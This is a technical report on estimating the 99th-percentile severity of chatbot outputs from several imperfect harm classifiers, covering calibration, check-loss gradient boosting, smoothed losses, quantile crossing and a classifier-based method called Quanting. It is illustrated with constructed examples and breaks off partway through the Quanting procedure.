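# Estimating upper-tail quantiles of harm from ensembles of imperfect classifiers

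## Harm scores, imperfect classifiers and upper quantiles

A harm classifier is a program that scores how likely a text, such as a request to a chatbot or the chatbot's answer, is to be harmful. AI companies run these classifiers on the outputs of their language models because people cannot read everything a deployed model writes. Every classifier makes mistakes, so operators often have reason to run several and combine the scores. One way to combine them is to estimate an upper quantile of severity, such as the 99th percentile, which is the severity that only 1% of outputs with those scores would exceed.

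Average harm would be easier to estimate, but a moderator can know that a type of output is harmless on average without knowing whether one in fifty such outputs contains working instructions for a poison.

### What a classifier's score means

Most recent harm classifiers are language models trained to answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". According to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), these models do not directly output a probability for each class, so anyone who wants a score has to derive it, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to those two words, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

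To turn the score into a decision, an operator picks a threshold, often 0.5, and flags everything above it. The true positive rate is the share of harmful outputs flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. A high false positive rate means blocking a lot of safe content, and a low true positive rate means letting unsafe content through to users. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for these classifiers, weighs these two errors against each other.

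Classifiers differ widely. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared twelve existing classifiers with one of their own, partly on harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 5% of these prompts, WildGuard about 23%, and the smaller of two Granite Guardian models 72%. The largest ShieldGemma model flagged only 2%, but at the same 0.5 threshold it came last or nearly last on most test sets that mixed harmful and harmless items.

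A classifier can also rank outputs correctly but assign them the wrong probabilities. In the same comparison, the largest Qwen3Guard model ranked unsafe items best on average, yet Lek and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, against 0.0875 for their own classifier. This error is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy after predictions are grouped by confidence, so Qwen3Guard's confidence was off by about 14 percentage points on average. Bad probabilities matter less here than bad ordering, because the scores are only inputs to a model fitted to human ratings, and that model can learn how much harm a score of 0.7 from a given classifier indicates. A classifier that supplies these input scores is called a base classifier.

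### Severity ratings and the constructed example

Severity is a graded measure of how harmful an output is, and people normally assign it. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators rated model responses on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", where the top grade meant severe and potentially irreversible harm. The first phase produced 47,408 ratings of 2,904 responses, or about 16 per response. Collecting so many ratings is expensive, and some researchers use a model instead. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) used a reasoning model to assign one of four grades, which combine the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm. Quantiles of such grades therefore reflect likelihood as well as severity.

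Raters only partly agree on severity. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of disability-related harms, four annotators rated how harmful a set of prompts was. Their agreement on the severity scales had an alpha of 0.43 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One annotator's median rating was 2 and another's was 4, although all four ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. An estimated 99th percentile of "60 out of 100" therefore depends on who did the rating, unlike a temperature reading.

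This report uses one constructed example throughout, a set of 10,000 model outputs, each with a human severity rating from 0 to 100 and scores from five base classifiers. A random 6,000 are for fitting the model, 2,000 for calibration (correcting the fitted estimates so that the share of ratings at or below them matches the stated level) and 2,000 for testing. The calibration and test outputs are held-out data, meaning labelled outputs that aren't used in fitting. The target level, τ, is 0.99.

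### The conditional quantile

Write $Y$ for the severity of an output and $X$ for its five scores. Let $F(y \mid x) = P(Y \le y \mid X = x)$ be the share of outputs with scores $x$ whose severity is at most $y$. The conditional quantile at level τ is

$$q_\tau(x) = \inf\{\,y : F(y \mid x) \ge \tau\,\}.$$

The τ-quantile of severity, given a set of classifier scores, is the lowest severity that at least a share τ of the outputs with those scores do not exceed. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) defines the quantile of a predictor's loss in the same way, but without conditioning on scores. The definition needs "at least" because ratings cluster on a few values, so when τ = 0.99 there may be no severity with exactly 99% of the outputs at or below it.

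In a constructed group of 1,000 outputs that all have the same five scores, human raters gave 900 a severity of 0, 85 a severity of 20, 5 a severity of 40 and 10 a severity of 45. Only 985 outputs, or 98.5%, have a severity of 20 or less, which is below the required 99%. Including those at 40 brings the count to 990, so the 0.99-quantile is 40. The table shows this group as A, next to two more constructed groups of the same size. Its last column is used later.

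| Group | Severity ratings | Share above 0 | Mean severity | 0.99-quantile | Mean of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 at 0, 85 at 20, 5 at 40, 10 at 45 | 10% | 2.35 | 40 | 45 |
| B | 900 at 0, 85 at 20, 5 at 40, 10 at 100 | 10% | 2.90 | 40 | 100 |
| C | 900 at 0, 100 at 20 | 10% | 2.00 | 20 | 20 |

The 0.99-quantile of 40 describes group A as a whole, not any single output, and most outputs in the group have severity 0. The quantile depends on the text only through the scores, so a recipe and a threat with the same five scores get the same quantile. Only a better or an additional classifier could distinguish them.

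An output is an exceedance if its actual severity is above its estimated quantile. Coverage is the share of new outputs whose actual severity is at or below their estimated quantile. If the estimates in the constructed example were exactly right, about 20 of the 2,000 test outputs would be exceedances, or somewhat fewer because of ties.

In real data, each output has five scores recorded to several decimals, so hardly any two of the 6,000 outputs used for fitting match exactly, let alone 1,000. A model therefore has to pool outputs with similar scores. It can do this by minimising the check loss, an absolute error that weights overestimates and underestimates differently and whose expected value is smallest at the quantile.

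### Three quantities that are easy to mistake for it

A harm score is most often confused with the probability that an output is harmful, which many base classifiers are built to report. For example, a GitHub user quotes the documentation of Perspective API, a toxicity scorer, as explaining that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. The score does not measure how toxic the comment is. The user was asking whether another set of toxicity models reported that kind of probability or the extent of the toxicity, which cannot be determined from a number between 0 and 1 alone.

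The phrase "tail risk" makes matters worse. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it for the probability that a model answers a given query harmfully. Their judge in the main experiment returns five grades from 0 to 1, and they count anything from 0.75 up as harmful. They fix a severity and ask for a probability, whereas a quantile fixes a probability and asks for a severity. The link between the two is exact:

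$$q_\tau(x) \le y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(Y > y \mid x) \le 1 - \tau.$$

Knowing the probability at every possible cut-off would thus give every quantile, but a single cut-off gives much less information. For example, groups A and C both have a 10% chance of any harm, yet the 0.99-quantile is 40 in one and 20 in the other.

Expected severity is a different quantity again, and it can hide rare, severe harms. The three groups have means between 2.00 and 2.90 on a scale of 100, even though group B contains ten outputs with the worst possible rating. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for teaching chatbots what people prefer, also typically relies on an average, because it maximises average reward. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves rare harmful outputs insufficiently controlled.

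The final quantity is the quantile of the classifier scores themselves. If 1% of outputs score above 0.93 on some classifier, then 0.93 is the 99th percentile of its scores. This percentile is on the classifier's own scale and involves no human rating. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that machine scores have no inherent scale and need not even rise when human ratings rise. In their example, a toxicity score of 0.85 could mark a sentence as very toxic at work but acceptable in a historical study. This point does not depend on their experiments, which do not measure how much machine scores disagree with people, since the "human" ratings came from the toxicity model Detoxify and the "machine" ratings from a copy retrained on biased data. The highest of five classifiers' scores for an output is not a measure of severity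 either.

### Yes-or-no harm

Suppose raters only say whether an output is harmful, with $Y = 1$ for yes and $Y = 0$ for no, and let $p(x)$ be the probability of a yes given the scores. The share of outputs at or below 0 is then $1 - p(x)$. The definition gives

$$q_\tau(x) = 0 \ \text{ if } p(x) \le 1 - \tau, \qquad q_\tau(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } p(x) > 1 - \tau.$$

At τ = 0.99, the quantile is 0 until the probability of harm, $p(x)$, exceeds 1%, and then it jumps to 1. An output with a 1.1% chance of being harmful therefore gets the same value as one with a 95% chance. An ordinary classifier with well-calibrated probabilities and a threshold of 0.01 gives the same information much more simply.

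The method needs graded severity, because otherwise it reduces to thresholding a probability. This limits its use in practice, since many existing judgements of harm are yes-or-no. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark of methods for judging harmfulness, lists many studies with binary judgements and a few with ratings from 1 to 10 or in five levels. Coarse grades help only partly. On a five-level scale the quantile can take only five values, and it moves up a level when the probability of reaching the next level passes 1%. Ratings from 0 to 100 allow a much finer answer, provided that raters don't use only a few values, such as 0, 50 and 100.

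The grades do not have to be evenly spaced, though. If we rescale severity with any increasing function, the new 0.99-quantile is that function applied to the old one. Raters who agree on the order of harms but disagree on how far apart they are can therefore still agree on which output is at the 99th percentile. An average does not have this property, which matters for the main alternative to the quantile.

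### What lies beyond the quantile

Groups A and B have the same 0.99-quantile, 40. The ten worst outputs, which lie above that quantile, have severity 45 in A and 100 in B. A system that reports only the quantile would give the same value for both groups.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which the finance literature also calls expected shortfall, is the average severity in the worst $1 - \tau$ share of cases:

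$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(x) = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 q_u(x)\,du.$$

At τ = 0.99 this gives 45 for group A and 100 for group B, as shown in the last column of the table. The quantile itself is called value-at-risk in finance. In the framework of Snell and colleagues, both measures are weighted averages of quantiles. Value-at-risk puts all the weight on one level, and CVaR spreads it evenly over every level from τ up. Some authors define CVaR as the average over all cases at or above the quantile, which matches the definition used here for a continuous distribution but not for ratings. For group B, that average includes the five outputs tied at 40 and comes to 80.

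Chen and colleagues, whose method calibrates machine scores against human ratings, argue that quantiles often understate tail risk because they carry no information from the more extreme quantiles, and they call CVaR better suited. *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* (Yamai and Yoshiba, 2005) showed that this omission can cause serious problems for concentrated credit portfolios and for currency positions under market stress. The omission matters more when somebody optimises the measure, because a developer who has to bring the 99th percentile down to 40 can succeed while the worst 1% stays as bad as before or gets worse. The talk abstract *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* reports that in many simple problems, optimising value-at-risk generally leads to non-robust solutions and optimising expected shortfall to robust ones.

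It is less clear how much a tail measure changes the ranking of models in practice. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three language models to judge eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and computed the CVaR of a harm score at level 0.95. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50). No other pair changed order, so the two measures ranked the models almost identically. The 8% gap in CVaR rests on the worst 45 or so prompts for each model, and is far smaller than the "more than twofold" differences between models with similar averages claimed in the abstract.

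The reply to Chen and colleagues is that CVaR depends on the cases that are hardest to observe. In the constructed test set, the worst 1% is 20 outputs. If a rater changes one of their ratings from 50 to 100, the CVaR rises by 2.5 points, while the 99th percentile stays the same if it is below 50. Among 200 test outputs with similar scores, the worst 1% is two outputs, and the same change raises the CVaR by 25 points. Yamai and Yoshiba themselves found that expected shortfall needs a larger sample than value-at-risk for the same accuracy. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, also found CVaR less robust than a quantile computed from historical data. Bartl and Eckstein (2024), in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, note that when losses are heavy-tailed, the usual estimate of CVaR performs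 poorly and altering a single data point can distort it badly.

Part of that criticism is weaker when severity stops at 100, because no single rating can then shift the average without limit. But two outputs rated 100 may differ enormously in the harm they could do, and CVaR on a bounded scale treats them as equal. Abhishek and colleagues had a similar problem with a harm score capped at 1, where ten of their eleven models had a CVaR above 0.96, and they moved to an uncapped logarithmic scale to spread the models out. The choice of scale then strongly affects CVaR, because an average of the worst cases changes with the spacing of the grades in a way that a quantile does not.

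The quantile is also hard to estimate. In *Why risk is so hard to measure*, Danielsson and Zhou (2015) describe risk forecasts in general as extremely uncertain at small sample sizes. In *Comparative analyses of expected shortfall and value-at-risk under market stress*, Yamai and Yoshiba found in simulations that both expected shortfall and value-at-risk may underestimate the risk of assets with fat tails. Most of the evidence on estimating such tails comes from finance and general statistics. The evidence from harm data is mainly classifier error rates, rating studies and a few tail measurements that rely on machine judges, and direct tests of the whole method are lacking.

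With 10,000 rated outputs, the 0.99-quantile is the more defensible target for estimates that vary with the scores. CVaR is also worth reporting for the whole test set, where the tail has at least 20 outputs to average, along with the individual ratings of those outputs.

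## The check loss and how boosting minimises it

A model can learn to predict an upper quantile of severity by minimising the check loss, which penalises predictions that are too low far more than predictions that are too high. Models that predict average severity usually minimise squared error instead. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, can minimise the check loss without assuming how the five classifier scores relate to severity.

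### Why the minimum lies at the quantile

Let $q$ be the prediction and $u = y - q$ the residual, which is the actual severity minus the prediction. The check loss at level τ is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\,u & \text{if } u \ge 0,\\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.99, the loss is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 for a prediction that is 10 points too low and 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for one that is 10 points too high. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

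To find the best prediction for a group of outputs with the same scores, suppose that all of them get the prediction $q$, and raise $q$ by a tiny amount ε. The loss falls by τε for each output with a severity above $q$, and it rises by (1 − τ)ε for each output at or below $q$. The shares of these two kinds of output are $1 - F(q)$ and $F(q)$, so the slope of the expected loss $L$ is

$$L'(q) = (1-\tau)\,F(q) - \tau\,\bigl(1 - F(q)\bigr) = F(q) - \tau.$$

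Below the τ-quantile, $F(q)$ is less than τ, so the slope is negative and raising the prediction reduces the expected loss. From the τ-quantile upwards, $F(q)$ is at least τ, so the slope is zero or positive. The expected loss is therefore smallest at the τ-quantile. The argument also holds when ratings are tied, because $F(q) - \tau$ is then the slope just to the right of $q$.

More than one prediction can minimise the loss, however. If $F(q)$ equals τ exactly over some stretch, the loss is flat there. This happens in constructed group B from the previous section, where 990 of the 1,000 outputs have a severity of 40 or less and the other ten have 100. Predictions of 40 and 100 both give a total loss of 971. The 0.99-quantile is 40 only because it is defined as the lowest of the minimising values.

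Ordinary sample quantiles can be found by solving a simple minimisation problem. In *Regression Quantiles*, Bassett and Koenker (1978) extended this problem to linear models, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the predictors. In a linear model of harm, a rise of 0.1 in one classifier's score would always add the same number of severity points, whatever the other four scores were. Trees avoid this assumption, which is a poor fit for classifiers that fail on different kinds of text.

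### Gradient boosting step by step

A decision tree sorts outputs into groups, called leaves, according to whether particular scores exceed particular thresholds. It assigns the same number to every output in a leaf. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 1999) describes how to build a predictor for almost any loss by adding such trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. With the check loss, the procedure is as follows.

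1. Give every output the same starting prediction, the τ-quantile of all severities in the fitting data.
2. Compute each output's negative gradient, which shows in which direction, and how fast, a change in its prediction reduces its loss. It is τ if the severity is above the prediction and τ − 1 if the severity is at or below it.
3. Fit a small tree to these gradients by least squares, with the classifier scores as inputs.
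4. Keep the tree's groups but throw away its leaf values. Give each leaf the τ-quantile of its own residuals instead.
5. Multiply the leaf values by a small number, the shrinkage factor, and add them to the predictions.
6. Repeat from step 2, and stop when the check loss on outputs outside the fit no longer falls.

Friedman worked this out in his 1999 report for the absolute error (τ = 0.5), where each tree is fitted to the signs of the residuals and each leaf is then assigned the median of its residuals. *Predicting Regression Probability Distributions with Imperfect Data Through Optimal Transformations* (2020) credits the 2001 journal version with suggesting the loss for other levels. Brian Kriegler contributed the implementation in the R package gbm and, with Richard Berk, applied the method to estimate the number of homeless people in small areas of Los Angeles.

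Step 4 is necessary because the tree's own leaf values are averages of gradients, which all lie between τ − 1 and τ. At level 0.99, a single round could raise a prediction by at most 0.99 severity points and lower it by at most 0.01, even before shrinkage. If the starting prediction in a leaf were 30 points too high, correcting it would take at least 3,000 rounds.

Shrinkage slows the fit so that no single tree has much influence. In *Generalized Boosted Models* (2024), the guide to gbm, Ridgeway recommends shrinkage factors between 0.01 and 0.001, with 3,000 to 10,000 rounds. He also rejects the old claim that boosting seldom overfits, so the number of rounds has to be chosen using data outside the fit. In the constructed example, that data has to come from the 6,000 fitting outputs, because the calibration outputs would no longer be independent of the model if they were used to choose when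 to stop. Setting aside a fifth gives 1,200 outputs, of which only about 12 lie above the 0.99-quantile. Five-fold cross-validation fits five models, each without a different fifth of the data, so all 60 or so outputs in the tail help to choose the number of rounds. Ridgeway compared stopping methods on 13 datasets and found cross-validation consistently the best.

### One round by hand

Suppose ten constructed outputs have severities 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 40 and 90, and τ is 0.9. If the prediction for all ten is 40, it is 50 points too low for the output at 90, which adds 45 to the loss. For the other nine outputs, the predictions are too high by 300 points in total, which adds 30, so the total loss is 75. A prediction of 90 is too high by 750 points in total, which also gives a loss of 75. Between 40 and 90, each one-point increase in the prediction reduces the loss on the worst output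 by 0.9 and raises it by 0.1 on each of the other nine, so the total stays the same. Every value from 40 to 90 therefore minimises the loss. Outside that range the loss is higher, at 107 for a prediction of 8 and 85 for a prediction of 100.

The definition of the quantile gives a starting prediction of 40. Many statistics programs interpolate between neighbouring values by default and would start at 45, which has the same check loss.

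The table shows one round of boosting on the ten outputs. The only input is one base classifier, the tree has two leaves, and the shrinkage factor is 0.1. All the scores are invented for this example.

| Classifier score | Severity | Start | Negative gradient | Residual | Leaf value | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 40 | −0.1 | −40 | −32 | 36.8 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 40 | −0.1 | −38 | −32 | 36.8 |
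| 0.12 | 0 | 40 | −0.1 | −40 | −32 | 36.8 |
| 0.21 | 1 | 40 | −0.1 | −39 | −32 | 36.8 |
| 0.34 | 5 | 40 | −0.1 | −35 | −32 | 36.8 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 40 | −0.1 | −37 | −32 | 36.8 |
| 0.55 | 8 | 40 | −0.1 | −32 | −32 | 36.8 |
| 0.71 | 90 | 40 | 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 45.0 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 40 | −0.1 | −39 | 50 | 45.0 |
| 0.92 | 40 | 40 | −0.1 | 0 | 50 | 45.0 |

Only the output at 90 lies above the starting prediction, so it alone has a gradient of 0.9. The least-squares split puts this output in the smallest possible group, which here is the three outputs with scores above 0.63. The 0.9-quantile of the residuals in each leaf is the largest residual, which is 50 in this leaf and −32 in the other leaf of seven outputs. Adding a tenth of each value to the predictions in its leaf reduces the total loss from 75 to 69.26.

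In the second round, the output with severity 90 is still the only one above its prediction, so the gradients are unchanged and the tree makes the same split. Each further round closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After ten rounds the predictions are 19.2 and 72.6. With more rounds they would approach 8 and 90, the largest severity in each leaf, although the largest of three severities is a weak guide to how severe a new output with a high score might be.

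### Zheng's QBoost

Zheng (2010), in *Boosting based conditional quantile estimation for regression and binary classification*, introduced a form of this procedure called QBoost, and Zheng (2012), in *QBoost*, reported fuller experiments. QBoost follows the loop above, but in the main tests each round fits a straight line in one predictor to the gradients, instead of a tree, and adds a tenth of that line to the prediction. A sum of straight lines is a linear model, so Zheng could compare boosting with ordinary linear quantile regression on equal terms.

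The tests randomly split each of five public datasets into 80% for fitting and 20% for testing, and repeated the split 500 times at quantile levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. QBoost had the lower average check loss in all 15 comparisons. The table gives the results at 0.75, the highest level tested.

| Dataset | Rows | Ordinary quantile regression | QBoost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine quality | 1,599 | 19.40 | 19.16 | 1.2% |
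| White wine quality | 4,898 | 62.03 | 61.78 | 0.4% |
| Forest fires | 517 | 9.56 | 9.14 | 4.4% |
| Concrete slump | 103 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 11.6% |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 13.63 | 13.52 | 0.8% |

The gain is clearest on the smallest dataset and close to zero on the largest. This fits Zheng's suggestion that the small step size restrains the coefficients, since restraint helps most when data are scarce. Zheng also reports p-values below 2% in 11 of the 15 comparisons. These are probably too small, because the 500 splits reuse the same rows and a standard z-test assumes independent runs.

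Zheng's claim that QBoost is "more robust to noisy predictors" sounds relevant to a set of error-prone classifiers. Zheng tested it in regression by adding 20 columns of random numbers to the concrete slump data, which has 103 rows and seven real predictors. Zheng dropped every predictor whose coefficient was below 1% of the sum of all coefficients in absolute value, and counted the random columns that remained. Ordinary quantile regression kept between 7 and 10 of them on average, and QBoost kept about one.

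QBoost was thus much better at discarding useless columns, but its advantage in prediction was smaller. At level 0.75, the test loss with the random columns was 1.27 for QBoost and 1.28 for the ordinary method. Without those columns the losses were 0.84 and 0.95, so adding them raised QBoost's loss by 51% and the ordinary method's by 35%. At the median, however, adding them raised QBoost's loss by 24% and the ordinary method's by 38%.

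The more serious problem is that the "noisy" columns were random and unrelated to the outcome, so the right response was to ignore them. A harm classifier that misses some threats and flags some recipes still carries information about severity, which would be lost if the model ignored it. Its errors may also coincide with those of the other four classifiers, a pattern that independent random columns cannot reproduce. Zheng's result supports boosting as a way to cope with irrelevant inputs, such as fifty text statistics added to the five scores, but it gives no evidence about classifiers that are informative and sometimes wrong.

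QBoost also has a version for yes-or-no outcomes. It assigns a case to the positive class when its probability of being positive exceeds 1 − τ, the same cut-off that the definition of the quantile gives for yes-or-no harm. On 1,000 German credit records, Zheng's version built from one-split trees had an error rate of 28.50%, and 28.55% with 20 random columns added. Among other boosting methods, LogitBoost's error rose from 28.81% to 32.68%, but AdaBoost's rose only from 29.99% to 30.05%, so resistance to irrelevant columns isn't unique to quantile boosting.

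### What changes at level 0.99

Zheng's highest quantile level was 0.75, where a quarter of the data lies above the quantile. At 0.99, only 1% does. In the constructed fitting set, at most 60 of the 6,000 outputs lie above the starting prediction. Those outputs have a gradient of 0.99, and the rest have a gradient of −0.01.

The gradient also does not depend on the size of the error. If the current prediction is 40, outputs with severities 41 and 100 both have a gradient of 0.99, so separating them does not improve the tree's fit. A base classifier that distinguishes moderate from extreme harm very well therefore does not help the tree until predictions in that region have risen past the moderate cases. In effect, each tree predicts only whether an output's severity exceeds its current prediction.

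Friedman considered this a strength because a few wild measurements can't distort the fit, and he recommended the method for "less than clean data". With harm ratings, it limits the damage when a rater types 100 instead of 10, but it also means that a correct rating of 100 has no more influence on the shape of the tree than a rating just above the prediction.

The leaves themselves have too little data. The τ-quantile of $n$ residuals is the one with rank $\lceil \tau n \rceil$ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. For $n = 99$ and τ = 0.99 the rank is 99, so the leaf returns its largest residual, as does every leaf with fewer than 100 outputs. If all outputs in such a leaf have the same current prediction, as in the first round, the update moves them all towards the largest severity in the leaf, so a single rating determines the leaf's value. With 100 outputs the leaf returns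 the second-largest residual, and with 750 the eighth-largest.

This limits the size of the trees. A tree with 64 leaves would have an average of about 94 of the 6,000 outputs in each, and a leaf of that size would return its maximum. A tree with eight leaves would have about 750 in each if it split them evenly, but it usually won't, because least squares tends to produce small leaves with many exceedances, as the example with ten outputs showed. The person fitting the model therefore has to set a minimum leaf size, and at this quantile level several hundred outputs is more sensible than the handful that would be enough for predicting an average. A pattern of scores that occurs in only 80 outputs then can't have its own leaf, though the sum of many trees with different splits can still give it a somewhat different estimate from similar patterns.

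According to the documentation of compboost, another R package for boosting, the quantile loss gives estimates with more variance than squared error does, so precise predictions need more data. Chapelle, Vayatis and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions*, point out that the usual proofs that boosting converges don't cover the check loss, because they assume a smooth loss and the check loss has a corner at zero. They add that boosted models trained on it have performed satisfactorily in practice.

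### Smoothed versions of the loss

The corner causes a problem in XGBoost, a widely used boosting program. XGBoost normally approximates the loss by a parabola around the current prediction and uses its second derivative to decide where to split and how far to move. The second derivative of the check loss is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. Yao and Franklin (2026), in *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost*, explain that XGBoost's built-in quantile option therefore sets the second derivative to 1 for every unweighted observation. The fit then works much like ordinary gradient boosting and loses some of XGBoost's usual speed.

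The alternative is to round off the corner. One version replaces it with a parabola inside a narrow band around zero, as in the Huber loss from robust statistics, but the second derivative is still zero outside the band. Sluijterman and colleagues (2024), in *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss*, proposed a curve that bends everywhere:

$$L_{\tau,s}(u) = \left(\tau - \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan\tfrac{u}{s}\right)u + \tfrac{s}{\pi},$$

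where a larger $s$ means more smoothing. Yao and Franklin use convolution, which replaces the loss at $u$ by its average over small random shifts of $u$. For normally distributed shifts with standard deviation $h$, the negative gradient becomes $\tau - \Phi(-u/h)$, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Instead of jumping from τ − 1 to τ at zero, it climbs gradually, so an output just above its prediction now pulls less than one far above it. Beyond two or three times $h$ the gradient is again almost constant, and 41 points too low counts the same as 60.

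Smoothing can bias the estimate, and the bias matters most in the tail. *Multivariate Boosted Trees and Applications to Forecasting and Control* (2020) notes that the minimiser of a smoothed loss is no longer guaranteed to be the quantile, and that reducing the smoothing brings back the yes-or-no problem. Convolution averages the loss over random shifts, which is the same as adding random noise to the severities, so the minimiser is the τ-quantile of severity plus noise. Suppose a group of constructed outputs all have severity 0. Their true 0.99-quantile is 0, but the smoothed estimate is the 99th percentile of the noise, or 2.33 times $h$. With $h$ equal to 5 severity points, harmless outputs would get an estimate of nearly 12. The estimated median would still be 0, because the noise cancels out there.

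Yao and Franklin found that the arctan loss was the most sensitive to this setting. In their simulation, raising $s$ from 0.1 to 1.0 widened the intervals between the estimated 5th and 95th percentiles from 0.25 to 1.43 times the full range of the data, which is too wide to be useful. They measured $s$ and $h$ in standard deviations of the outcome. Severity ratings with many zeros and a few very high values may have a standard deviation of 10 points or more, so even $h = 0.5$ would smooth the loss heavily for the harmless majority.

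### When curves for different levels cross

An operator may want the 95th percentile as well as the 99th, and estimating CVaR from quantiles requires several levels above 0.99. The simplest approach is to fit a separate boosted model for each level. Because the models are fitted separately, their estimates can be in the wrong order. For example, an output might have an estimated 95th percentile of 38 and an estimated 99th percentile of 31. This is called quantile crossing. True quantiles can't cross, because a severity that 99% of outputs do not exceed can't be lower than one that 95% do not exceed.

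Crossing is common. Yao and Franklin predicted daily fine-particle pollution at each of 53 monitoring sites in northern California, using data from the other 52. With a separate model for each level, the share of observations with at least one crossing reached 97% for the Huber version and 84% for the convolution versions at low smoothing. Sharing one set of trees among all levels, so that each leaf holds a quantile for every level, greatly reduced crossing but did not always eliminate it. The table shows some results with shared trees. The error measure, the continuous ranked probability score, is twice the average check loss across levels, and lower is better.

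| Loss | Smoothing | Error | Observations with a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check loss, built-in option | none | 1.18 | 22% |
| Huber | 0.5 | 1.59 | 31% |
| Huber | 1.0 | 1.21 | 4% |
| Arctan | 0.1 | 1.20 | 2% |
| Arctan | 0.5 | 1.79 | 0% |
| Convolution, normal | 0.1 | 2.53 | 57% |
| Convolution, normal | 0.5 | 1.36 | 0% |
| Convolution, normal | 1.0 | 1.89 | 0% |

Yao and Franklin favour the convolution loss, but on these data the plain check loss had the lowest error, and the arctan loss with little smoothing nearly matched it with far fewer crossings. Convolution has better support in the simulation, where the actual number of days above a pollution limit of 35 was 845. The two convolution versions predicted 851 and 890, compared with 919 for the built-in option and 1,061 for the arctan loss. When they raised the limit to 50, further into the tail, almost every method did worse on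 almost every measure. The highest level they fitted was 0.95, so neither experiment shows how any of these losses behaves at 0.99.

Chapelle and colleagues got a similar result with a different kind of sharing. Their method fits one tree per round to the gradients of a single randomly chosen level, then uses that tree's leaves to update every level. On simulated data with 20 levels, more than half of XGBoost's quantile curves crossed another curve and none of theirs did, though they say crossings can still happen when the levels are close together. On baseball salary data, the two methods had similar test errors. Their method was much faster with many levels, as XGBoost took more than 50 times as long for 128 levels as for one.

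The percentages from these studies aren't comparable. Yao and Franklin count observations with any crossing, and that share can only grow as more levels are added. Chapelle and colleagues count curves. *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) follows Chernozhukov and colleagues (2010) and counts the individual estimates that change when all estimates for an observation are sorted.

Sorting is also the cheapest repair. In the example above it would make 31 the estimate at level 0.95 and 38 the estimate at level 0.99. It can't raise the total check loss, whatever the actual severity turns out to be. The loss can be written as

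$$\rho_\tau(y - q) = \tau\,(y - q) + \max(q - y,\,0),$$

and swapping two predictions leaves the sum of the second terms unchanged. The sum of the first terms falls, because the larger prediction now goes with the larger τ. Here the total falls by (0.99 − 0.95) × (38 − 31) = 0.28 for every output. The improvement is in the total over both levels, and the loss at 0.99 alone can go up for some outputs.

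Sorting only rearranges the estimates, so if both are too low they stay too low. A stricter approach fits the quantile levels jointly and requires the estimates to be in the right order. *A Roof Over Risk* (2026), a study of the risk of falling house prices in Hungary, does this for linear quantile regression, but reports that joint fitting works poorly when a predictor matters at some levels and not at others.

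Harm classifiers could easily have this property. A classifier for weapon-making instructions might help a great deal in predicting the 99th percentile of severity in ordinary chatbot answers without helping to predict the median. Chapelle and colleagues criticise the usual shared trees for a related reason: using them often means assuming that all quantile levels respond to the inputs in the same way. If one model covered levels from 0.05 to 0.95, most of its splits would fit the bulk of the distribution, where harm is near zero.

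If an operator needs only the 99th percentile, the better choice is therefore a separate model for that level, fitted with the plain check loss, small trees and large leaves. A second model at level 0.95 is still worth fitting because it provides a check without new ratings. Wherever its estimate is higher than the 0.99 model's, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

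## Building an upper quantile from separate classifiers or separate estimates

Boosting with the check loss fits the quantile in a single model. A developer can also build the quantile from yes-or-no classifiers, each trained to predict whether an output reaches a particular severity. A developer who already has several estimates can average them instead, but two common ways of averaging give very different results in the tail.

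### Quanting

*Predicting Conditional Quantiles via Reduction to Classification* (Langford, Oliveira and Zadrozny, 2012) calls the classifier method Quanting. The conference version dates from 2006, according to the web page *Machine Learning Reductions*. The page also lists Probing, an earlier method by two of the same authors that uses a similar technique for squared-error regression. Quanting needs outcomes between 0 and 1, so a severity of 40 is entered as 0.40.

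1. Choose a set of thresholds $t$ between 0 and 1.
2. For each threshold, label every fitting output "yes" if its severity is at least $t$ and "no" otherwise.
3. Train a classifier on these labels, with weight τ on each yes and 1 − τ on each no.
4. For a new output, run all the classifiers. The share of thresholds with a yes is the estimated quantile.

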